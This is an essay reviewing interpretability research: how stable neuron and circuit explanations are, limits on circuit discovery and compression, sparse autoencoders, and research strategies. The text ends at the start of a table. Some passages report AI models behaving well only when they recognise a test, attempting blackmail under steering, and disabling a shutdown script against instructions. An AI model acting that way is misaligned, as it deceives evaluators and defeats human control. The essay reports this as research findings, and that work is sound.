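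The objection is right for a decision that a lender has already made. Suppose the lender uses Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and give the others a weight of zero. If the deployed model kept only the debt ratio, income played no part in rejecting the applicant. An average over 25 retrained models would list both, so the lender would give a reason that its model never used. Caraker and colleagues recommend this kind of joint reason for rejection letters, although they accept that someone debugging a deployed model needs that model's own scores.

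They also overstate the problem for audits when they say that two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. That can happen if each auditor trains a new model, but two auditors who analyse the deployed model in the same way should agree, apart from any sampling error in the scores.

The objection fails when the claim is about more than one model. "Income is the main driver of default" is a claim about borrowers, and a ranking that changes with the random seed can't support it. A lender that retrains its model every month also needs to know whether last month's explanation still applies. In 43 per cent of cases in the researchers' simulation of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models was used.

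Using one frozen model doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) studies networks that predict whether a molecule causes mutations by passing information between neighbouring atoms. Some molecules have two identical chemical groups in symmetrical positions. The network computes the same values for both, so a method that respects the symmetry must give their corresponding bonds equal scores. But the usual explanation lists only the k highest-scoring bonds, and k may be too small to include both groups.

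With k = 10, the list included exactly one of the two groups in 6 of 25 such molecules, and the order in which the software stored the bonds determined which one. In all six, replacing that group with the other gave an explanation that the network treated as equivalent. Xu and colleagues also prove that, unless some smallest valid explanation is symmetrical, no rule can at once give a single answer, keep it as small as possible and treat identical parts alike.

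This result depends on exact symmetry, which is common in molecules but would be unusual among the neurons of a trained language model. However, it reveals a more general weakness in stability scores. Software that always breaks ties by storage order scores a perfect 1 for stability, while software that chooses randomly between the equivalent explanations scores 0.80, even though their explanations fit the network equally well. Xu and colleagues recommend listing interchangeable bonds together, which lengthened the list by an average of 0.43 bonds per molecule.

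## Is there a ceiling on how much of a network can be explained?

"Interpretability ceiling" has no settled meaning. Some people use it to mean that a particular method, such as the sparse autoencoder, has stopped improving. Others mean that no person could ever follow a full account of a large model, or that some questions about a network have no single right answer. A better method could remove a limit of the first kind, but it couldn't settle a question that has no single right answer, so we need to know which kind of limit a piece of evidence supports.

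In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts describes a common sceptical claim that meaningful interpretability is impossible because it conflicts with good performance. He thinks it is wiser to judge the research claim by claim than to dismiss the whole field.

### The cost of finding a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. The networks it considers have only layers of neurons, without attention. It calls a set of neurons a sufficient circuit for an input if deleting all the other neurons leaves the network's output for that input unchanged.

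We could find the smallest sufficient circuit by trying every set of neurons, but a network of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Complexity theorists study whether faster methods exist for such problems. They call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems have no such method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

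| Question about a network | Cost |
|---|---|
| Which neurons are above a threshold on one list of inputs and below it on another? | Polynomial time |
| What is one sufficient circuit for this input, and one neuron it can't do without? | Polynomial time |
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for this input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that works for every possible input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
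| Can removing at most u neurons change the output for this input? | NP-complete |
| How many sufficient circuits of at most u neurons does this input have? | #P-complete |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete, but manageable for small groups |

(An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard one whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The #P-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method either, on the same assumption.)

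The first row covers labels such as "this neuron detects curves". Checking a label takes little computation, only one run of the network per input, but choosing the inputs is hard because the label can depend on them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same BERT neuron seemed to mean something different in each collection of sentences.

A circuit that must work for every input is harder to find partly because it is harder to check. If a network has 30 on-off inputs, testing a proposed circuit on every combination takes more than a billion runs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set and fail on other data.

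No efficient method can count the circuits in every large network, so researchers will often be unable to tell whether a circuit is unique or how many alternatives it has. Méloux and colleagues could list all 85 perfect circuits in one of their networks because it had only a few neurons. Researchers can also test every combination in a small group of neurons, as Yavuz did with 12, but a group of 40 has about 1.1 trillion subsets.

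The hard searches remain hard even in networks with few layers. No efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most some fixed number of neurons.

The problem in the second row of the table is easier because its requirements are weaker. Suppose we put the neurons in any order and delete more and more of them from the front. With none deleted, the output is right, and with all deleted, we can assume it is wrong. In between, deleting one more neuron must change the output from right to wrong. We can find such a point among 36,864 neurons (as many as GPT2-small has in its MLP blocks) in at most 16 tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons still present just before that point form a sufficient circuit, and we know one neuron it can't do without, though the others may be useless.

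Adolfi and colleagues call this a quasi-minimal circuit, and they argue that automatic search methods such as ACDC are better suited to finding such circuits than to finding the smallest ones. A search that removes one component at a time can keep unnecessary components. For example, if one neuron adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one changes the score by 5, so the search keeps both, even though removing both would leave the score unchanged.

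### Hard in the worst case

An NP-hard problem probably has no efficient method that solves every case, but many cases people care about may still be easy. For example, the satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-complete, yet existing programs solve many large examples. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search for a small circuit on a single input translates efficiently into a satisfiability problem, so researchers could use those programs for it. The search for a circuit that works on every input probably has no such efficient translation.

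Training might also give networks structure, such as redundancy, that makes them easier to explain than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it, since current search methods often find unfaithful or inconsistent circuits.

Inconsistent results needn't come from computational hardness. Search methods can also seem to fail because researchers use them to answer the wrong question. For example, the apparent mistakes of three methods disappeared once Miller and colleagues made the methods and the answer key address the same question. Their network was tiny, so this doesn't show that the search is easy in large models.

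The theorems also apply only to circuits that reproduce the network's output exactly. Most researchers accept an approximate match, which Adolfi and colleagues leave to future work. Arora and colleagues found about 200 neurons that reproduced a model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly. That circuit is useful whether or not a smaller one exists. Computational difficulty therefore mainly limits what researchers can guarantee about a circuit, such as that it is the smallest or works on every input.

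### Can a person hold the explanation?

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to understand the result, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this may be impossible for large models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily work with is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the weights are more than a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's similar point from 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

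This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation of everything a model does. But people understand many things that don't fit in a paragraph, by dividing them into parts and looking up the details when they need them. There is also less to explain than the size of the file suggests. The file records the order and scale of ReLU neurons, for example, which an explanation can ignore. A network that adds numbers modulo 113 has many thousands of weights, but the clock formula can describe most of what it does in one line.

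*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes the idea precise with Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes a model f. Rao treats an explanation as a function g that approximates f. The central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, f and g differ on at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

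Whether an explanation's error on one input matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 correctly for all but one of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. "It adds modulo 113" is simpler than a full description of the network's behaviour. It is an excellent explanation for most purposes, but a poor one for somebody who depends on the network's answer for the exceptional pair.

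Some of Rao's stronger claims are false as stated. Rao claims that for a random function with yes-or-no outputs, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could list the answers for three quarters of the inputs, guess "no" for the rest, and be wrong on only about an eighth. The proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18 per cent of the full list. Rao also gives a minimum error for simple explanations of smooth functions. This minimum can't hold for every smooth function, because a function that always outputs zero is smooth and has a very short, exact explanation.

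### Adding the model's performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a complex task, a good model, a short explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all go together. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities for any input, as precisely as we like. Apart from small terms, their inequality is

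explanation length + average loss ≥ average complexity of the right output

All three quantities are in bits. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. The loss is the number of bits needed to pick out the right output using the model's probabilities. If the model gives that output a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The inequality holds because the explanation and those bits together are enough to reconstruct the output from the input, so their combined length can't be less than the output's complexity.

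For example, if the correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's average loss is 2,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte.

This inequality can never require an explanation much longer than a typical output, because we can always specify an output by writing it out in full. For a chatbot whose replies fill a page, it requires about a page at most. The limit is higher for longer outputs, such as images or a large batch of replies treated as one output. But the inequality alone doesn't show that a faithful account of a language model has to be terabytes long.

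A short description can also be useless as an explanation. We can specify a modular-addition network by giving the program that trained it, including the random seed and the line of code that generates the data. Running this program on the same hardware and software should reproduce the network, but reading the program doesn't reveal how the network adds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but not obviously easier to understand. Suzuki and Wang accept that shortness is necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

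### Explaining less than everything

The best reply to the compression argument is that researchers don't have to explain everything. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and Rao argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for some inputs. Most mechanistic interpretability already works this way. For example, an explanation of how a model chooses between "is" and "are" can leave out how the model answers chemistry questions.

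Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that these cases are often where the risks are. An explanation of a model's typical behaviour could therefore leave out the inputs that matter most for safety.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether the claim allows exceptions. A description of how the model usually makes verbs agree can leave them out, so it can be short and still be true. But the claim that the model will never help anyone build a weapon is false if there is even one exception. A short explanation could still establish that claim, for instance by showing that the model lacks some necessary knowledge. If the model's refusals depend on thousands of special cases, though, the explanation has to cover all of them.

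*The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that advanced AI systems will be computationally irreducible, which means that no shortcut can predict exactly what they will do. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. But if an AI system is irreducible, the quickest way to find out how it will behave in an environment is to run it there.

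One reader replied that we can't predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but we can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find out without much computation that a model checks whether it is being tested, even if they can't predict its next sentence. The essay's author agrees that rough predictions may be possible, though limited in scope. The essay relies mainly on an analogy with biological systems and doesn't prove that trained networks are irreducible. Biologists can often explain ecological changes they couldn't have predicted, so even if the analogy holds, irreducibility is a stronger argument against detailed forecasts than against explanations.

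### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The limits above are theoretical, but researchers have also seen particular methods stop improving. An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) examines what it misses.

They divided the error into two parts. If x is the activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, the error is x − x̂. They predicted as much of this error as possible with a linear function of x, which we can write as Bx. The share of the variance that remains unexplained is

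1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where R² is the share of the variance in x that x̂ + Bx explains. They call this remainder nonlinear error.

They then compared SAEs with larger and larger dictionaries, keeping the number of active features per token the same. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the total error fell but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In an invented example, a small SAE might leave 25 per cent of the variance unexplained, with 10 points from linear error and 15 from nonlinear error. A much larger one might leave 18 per cent, with linear error down to 3 points and nonlinear error still at 15. The fitted curve also suggested that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became.

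This is good evidence of a ceiling on one way of improving SAEs, but not on SAEs in general, because the nonlinear error fell when the researchers allowed more features to be active at once. However, allowing more active features made Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs less stable, so analysts using this type of SAE have to trade some stability for a more complete account of the activations.

Their JumpReLU SAE reduced that trade-off but still left about a tenth of the variance unexplained in one layer of a small, old model. This total doesn't separate linear from nonlinear error, so we can't tell from it whether the plateau Engels and colleagues found has moved.

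The unexplained share of the variance is also an imperfect measure of what is missing, because a large error in one direction may have no effect on later layers while a small error in another affects them strongly. The error also doesn't have to consist of features that nobody can understand. SAEs are built on the assumption that a model represents features as directions and uses only a few at a time, so they will miss anything the model represents in another way.

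### Disappointing results in use

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving SAEs a lower priority. According to AI Frontiers, they had found the results disappointing, and SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The result is a reason not to use those SAEs as detectors, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can explain anything. SAEs aren't trained to have a feature that matches harmful intent. A classifier trained on labelled messages learns to detect harmful intent directly, so it can detect it better without revealing how the model uses the information.

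Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Finding a circuit no longer has to take months of work by hand, because Arora and colleagues' method automatically scores every neuron in a model with 8 billion parameters. But the sensitivity to small changes in the input remains, as Ladner and Althoff's tests on paraphrased sentences showed in 2026.

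Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". That is too strong, since researchers can use small groups of neurons to control a model's answers in some tasks. Their essay also promotes representation engineering, a rival approach that one of them helped develop.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) estimates that the company's own method, attribution graphs, gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph is a diagram that uses the features of a kind of transcoder to trace how the model gets from one prompt to its answer.

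This figure depends on which prompts they chose and on what they found satisfying. Another team could get a higher figure just by using easier prompts or lower standards, so we can't measure progress since 2025 without repeating the test on the same prompts. Because the models are changing too, methods could improve every year and still explain a smaller share of what the newest models do. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also say it isn't clear that current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers.

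Single neurons provide the clearest example of a limit that moved. Cammarata's estimate of the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons that he could interpret rose from 1.7 to about 70 per cent in three years. A looser definition of "interpret" may explain part of the rise, but the model's weights had not changed, so the low figure can't have been a limit set by the network itself.

### Concepts that people can't learn

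Even a perfect method would be little help if the model used concepts that nobody could understand. The concepts that need explaining are those the model uses but people don't already understand. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that remain impossible to translate "alien concepts".

Interpretability can succeed if alien concepts are rare or unimportant, a hope that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that they can understand most of it. In both versions, people can use notes, computers and as much time as they need.

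Some people compare understanding to universal computation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand any other mind in the same way. But a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding it, so the comparison doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling on how much of a network can be explained.

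Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. They also leave the complexity class undefined, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle. Until someone defines it, a critic could call any unexplained behaviour alien, and an optimist could reply that we haven't worked on it long enough.

Modular addition gives some support to both sides. People don't normally add by rotating points around a circle, but researchers who found networks doing this could understand the method and write down its formula. Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks didn't fit that description, however, and those networks may use a method that nobody can understand or one that nobody has worked out yet.

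Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* emphasises that we have complete access to a model's weights and activations, so whatever is happening must be there to observe. This access is an advantage over neuroscience, but it isn't the same as understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox of the field that researchers know everything about a network's individual operations and still can't explain what the network is doing.

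They also describe limits that would remain even without alien concepts. They quote a saying from the interpretability community: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The best explanation depends on what its user wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

The best explanation also depends on the concepts and assumptions that researchers start with. An analyst who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, even if the results seem to come from the data alone. And an explanation of a model may not explain the product built around it. If a chatbot searches the web, runs code and calls other models, the cause of a mistake may lie outside the network that the researchers studied.

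### Which ceiling do the instability results support?

The instability results mainly show the limits of current methods. Retraining an SAE changed many of its features, and changing the search settings changed Mahale's description of a circuit, but neither result shows that a better method would also be unstable. Some of the instability is already avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues made SAE features more stable by pooling several dictionaries.

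These findings are much weaker evidence of a limit on human understanding. The XOR networks had thousands of explanations, each simple enough for a student to follow, and the difficulty was in choosing between them. But if an explanation of one model doesn't carry over to the next, researchers have to repeat much of the work after every retraining, and they may not have time to explain a model they could otherwise understand.

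Instability rules out some claims about the network but leaves many others intact. A behaviour may have no single correct circuit, because several circuits can meet the same criteria. If so, no amount of computing power or intelligence will find one. Similarly, the theorem about rankings of correlated inputs shows that no single ranking can match two models that actually rank the inputs differently.

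None of this makes the XOR network unknowable, because Alice and Bob disagreed only about which gate to name its output neuron after. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a unique ideal explanation, and they judge other explanations by how closely their intermediate steps match the model's activations. Alice's and Bob's accounts would do equally well on that test, because the activations are the same whichever gate the neuron is named after.

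The question "Which neurons make the model answer 'Scar'?" may have no single answer. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking something more specific, such as which subsets of 12 particular neurons change the answer when patched from a particular prompt. For a frozen network, that question has a single answer, although it may be a long list.

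## What should interpretability research aim for if neuron-level facts are unstable?

Some researchers still want to reverse-engineer whole networks. Others have given that up and build tools for particular problems instead. There are also proposals to study training, limit what people claim from an experiment, build networks that are easier to read, or describe a network's representations collectively. Most of these proposals respond to slow progress rather than to measurements of instability, so we have to work out how well each would work when neurons and circuits change.

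### Aim for the whole network

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which would find most of an advanced model's problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years. He considers the work urgent because AI may become extremely capable before anyone can examine it properly.

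Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, they had found at most about 3 per cent of Sonnet's concepts.

Anthropic also ran an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several teams found it, some using interpretability tools. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show the tools were necessary, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

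Amodei imagines researchers scanning a model, treating it and scanning it again, as a doctor would with a patient. Treating a model usually means training it further, so researchers would have to recognise the same features after that training, which is easier than recognising them in a model trained from scratch. Most of the universal neurons in Nandan and colleagues' GPT-2 models lasted from one checkpoint to the next, although they are a small minority of the models' neurons.

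Detecting most problems is a weaker goal than explaining everything a model does, so the compression argument counts less against it. But Amodei also hopes that researchers might block all jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), a goal that allows no exceptions.

Potts defends the ambitious goal in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a good reason to try. But people didn't design the computation inside the network, and a deployed chatbot is hardly closed or deterministic when it uses outside tools and picks words partly at random.

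### Judge methods by what they can do

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to share Amodei's ambition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains why it now picks problems that matter for safety and tests its methods on "proxy tasks". These are tasks that researchers can attempt on today's models to see whether they are making progress on a problem they expect in future ones.

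The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector built from a single pair of prompts. In its simplest form, such a vector is a difference between activations:

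v = h_test − h_ordinary

h_new = h − αv

Here h_test comes from a prompt that looks like a test, h_ordinary comes from one that doesn't, and α sets the strength of the change. When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They didn't need to know which neurons recognise tests. SAEs did no better than this simple vector.

The 8 per cent figure may depend on which vector was subtracted. The DeepMind team reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours of interest. If researchers try vectors until one produces misbehaviour, their choice affects the rate. Subtracting a vector might also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model, which researchers could test for by subtracting random vectors of the same size. The figure would be more convincing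 if vectors built in different ways gave similar rates.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and regrets judging them by reconstruction error, because it couldn't tell how useful a lower error was. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. The team still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a particular person or place.

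Sometimes the best method is to read what the model writes and change the prompt, without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when it was asked to allow the shutdown. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

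Building steering vectors from pairs of prompts avoids much of the trouble with unstable neurons. A vector from one model may be useless in another, but two prompts are enough to build a new one. Only the method has to work on the retrained model, and researchers could measure how often it does by trying it on models trained from several random seeds.

Success on a proxy task can still mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a more careful liar. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further and calls the whole approach "quietly broken".

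Potts thinks interpretability has already helped improve models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. But he concedes that he has no comparable example for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote this in August 2025, and the audit of Sonnet 4.5, which was released shortly afterwards, is closer to the kind of example he lacked.

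### Look for laws of training

Biderman and colleagues want explanations that apply to more than one set of weights. One way to get them is to study how training produces networks in general. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, which would predict the course of training as classical mechanics predicts the motion of objects. It would mostly describe broad quantities, such as how much error falls as networks grow, rather than individual neurons.

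A network with only two weights shows how training can produce a stable fact from unstable parts. Suppose the network turns an input x into abx, and we train it to output x, so it needs ab = 1. With a loss of ½(ab − 1)² and very small training steps, the weights change at these rates:

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b

db/dt = −(ab − 1)a

It follows that a² − b² never changes, because the two weights' contributions to it cancel. Here are two runs with different starting points.

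| Run | Starting a and b | Final a and b | Final ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 and 0 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1.5 | 0.62 and 1.62 | 1 |

Weight a is larger than weight b in one run but not in the other, yet both networks compute the same function. The rule that a² − b² stays constant explains how their weights came to differ. The example is a deep linear network, a family that Simon and colleagues list among the cases researchers can already solve exactly.

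Real networks are complicated, but some findings about their neurons already look like broad laws. In Dravid and colleagues' study, the number of neurons that matched across model families grew as a power of model size. But an auditor can't use these laws to determine whether a particular model deceives its users. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory won't describe everything and hope it will complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology.

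### Claim only what the evidence supports

Researchers could also keep their current methods and claim less. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a scheme from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. The paper illustrates the scheme with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Kind of claim | Question | What a positive result supports |
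|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Someone can read the information from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | This change has this effect on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model gave harmful help, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on this prompt |

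Evidence for a claim in one row doesn't establish a claim in a lower row, and Joshi and colleagues think researchers often ignore this. Low reconstruction error shows that an SAE has found one sparse description of the activations, but people treat its features as the model's real concepts. Similarly, an ablation that changes an answer doesn't show that the ablated circuit is the only one.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to know, what changes they can make to the model, and which explanations those changes can't tell apart. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in an analyst's texts, no amount of such data will separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature. The analyst needs some texts in which only the sentiment or only the topic changes.

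These rules would prevent some false disagreements, such as those that Miller and colleagues traced to different ablation methods. The rules also expose a weakness in the pragmatic approach, because we can't tell from a good score on a proxy task when the method will fail elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a precise change to one activation, because anyone with the weights can make the change and rerun the same prompt. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made a similar point in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, contrasting networks with brains, which nobody can rerun under identical conditions. Claims about concepts are much harder to check. To find out what a model would have done if it had classified a request as harmless, we first have to decide which activations to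 change, and there may be many options.

### Build networks that are easier to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the networks themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

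They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with a similar prediction loss. In one task, the model closes a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. A "detector" neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, while a "type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

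Their explanation of another circuit led to a correct prediction. The model determines how many square brackets to close by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the text so far. If two tokens carry a signal of 1 and the rest carry 0, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. This implies that the model will treat a long nested list as flat and close it wrongly. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Explanations should pass tests like this one, in which the prediction could easily have been false.

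These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the team had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Gao and colleagues didn't compare circuits across seeds. A circuit with nine connections is easy to read, but training with another seed might produce a different nine. Sheng and Fu trained models with three seeds at each sparsity level, but they pooled the seeds when comparing circuit sizes, and circuits of similar size can have different components.

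The small circuits may also be inaccurate. Drori (2026, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*) reproduced the main results on three natural-language tasks, then gave four lines of evidence that the search method finds unfaithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had tested their circuits by replacing everything outside a circuit with its average activation. They acknowledged that the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which uses the varied activations that occur in real text.

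Sparse networks could still help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated the change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

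Another option is to make a trained network sparse with further training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this to the attention connections in GPT-2, and the new circuits overlapped with the originals by only about 40 to 50 per cent. The paper describes this as expected, since the aim is to reorganise the computation. The low overlap also means that an explanation of the sparse version may not hold for the original.

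The company Guide Labs builds named concepts into a network from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label text with them. They then added a layer of concepts just before the model's output, so that each token's score is a sum. In outline, the score for token y is

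ℓ_y = Σ cᵢ(eᵢ · W_y) + u · W_y

where cᵢ is the strength of concept i, eᵢ is its direction, W_y holds the output weights for the token, and u is whatever the named concepts leave out. If "contract law" adds 3 to the score for "plaintiff", "sport" subtracts 1 and the remainder adds 2, the score is 4. A user can remove a concept and see exactly how that score changes.

This is far more efficient than weight sparsity. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In tests on smaller models, the penalty for adding concepts didn't grow with scale.

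The sum explains only the last step, though. It shows that "contract law" raised the score, but not how the many earlier layers detected contract law. The fixed library does solve one problem with retraining, because concept 500 can have the same name in every run. But only retraining with new seeds can show whether the model detects the concept in the same way each time.

### Describe representations in bulk

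SAE features, like GPT-2's neurons, may have stable properties as a population even if few recur individually. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained SAEs on language models before and after pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. It matched features between SAEs trained with different seeds if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features matched, far fewer than in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs.

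Yet the effect of pruning was consistent. In Gemma 3, deleting the 60 per cent of weights closest to zero reduced the share of matching features from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. In most conditions, this share varied by less than 0.2 percentage points between pairs of seeds. Another pruning method, Wanda, preserved more of the original features in every model at every level of pruning. An engineer could use that result to choose a pruning method without relying on any particular feature.

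In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identify a set of representations by its effect on what a model says. They look for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures an activation's effect on the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

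A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes when each activation rises slightly. Suppose raising one activation by a unit raises the later score for "spider" by 3 in one context, 1 in another and 2 in a third. The lens uses the average slope, 2, so an activation of 4 counts as 8 units towards "spider", even in a text where the model never uses the word. If an activation raises the score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average slope is zero and the lens gives it no weight.

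The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace", which in one neuroscience theory is the small part of the brain's activity available for reporting and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe how Anthropic's report changed before publication, partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny is useful but isn't replication, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* goes a little further by reproducing a small example on an open model.

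Averaging over contexts should make the lens less sensitive to the wording of any one prompt, but a retrained model would still need new slopes. The broader claim, that language models keep a limited set of concepts ready to report, could still be true of every model even if no direction recurs. Researchers could test it by applying the lens to models trained from several seeds. The lens is limited as a safety tool because it is designed to leave out any processing that the model can't put into words.

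### Which uses need which kind of stability?

These strategies suit different uses, and few uses need every kind of stability.

| Use | What has to stay the same | What can change |
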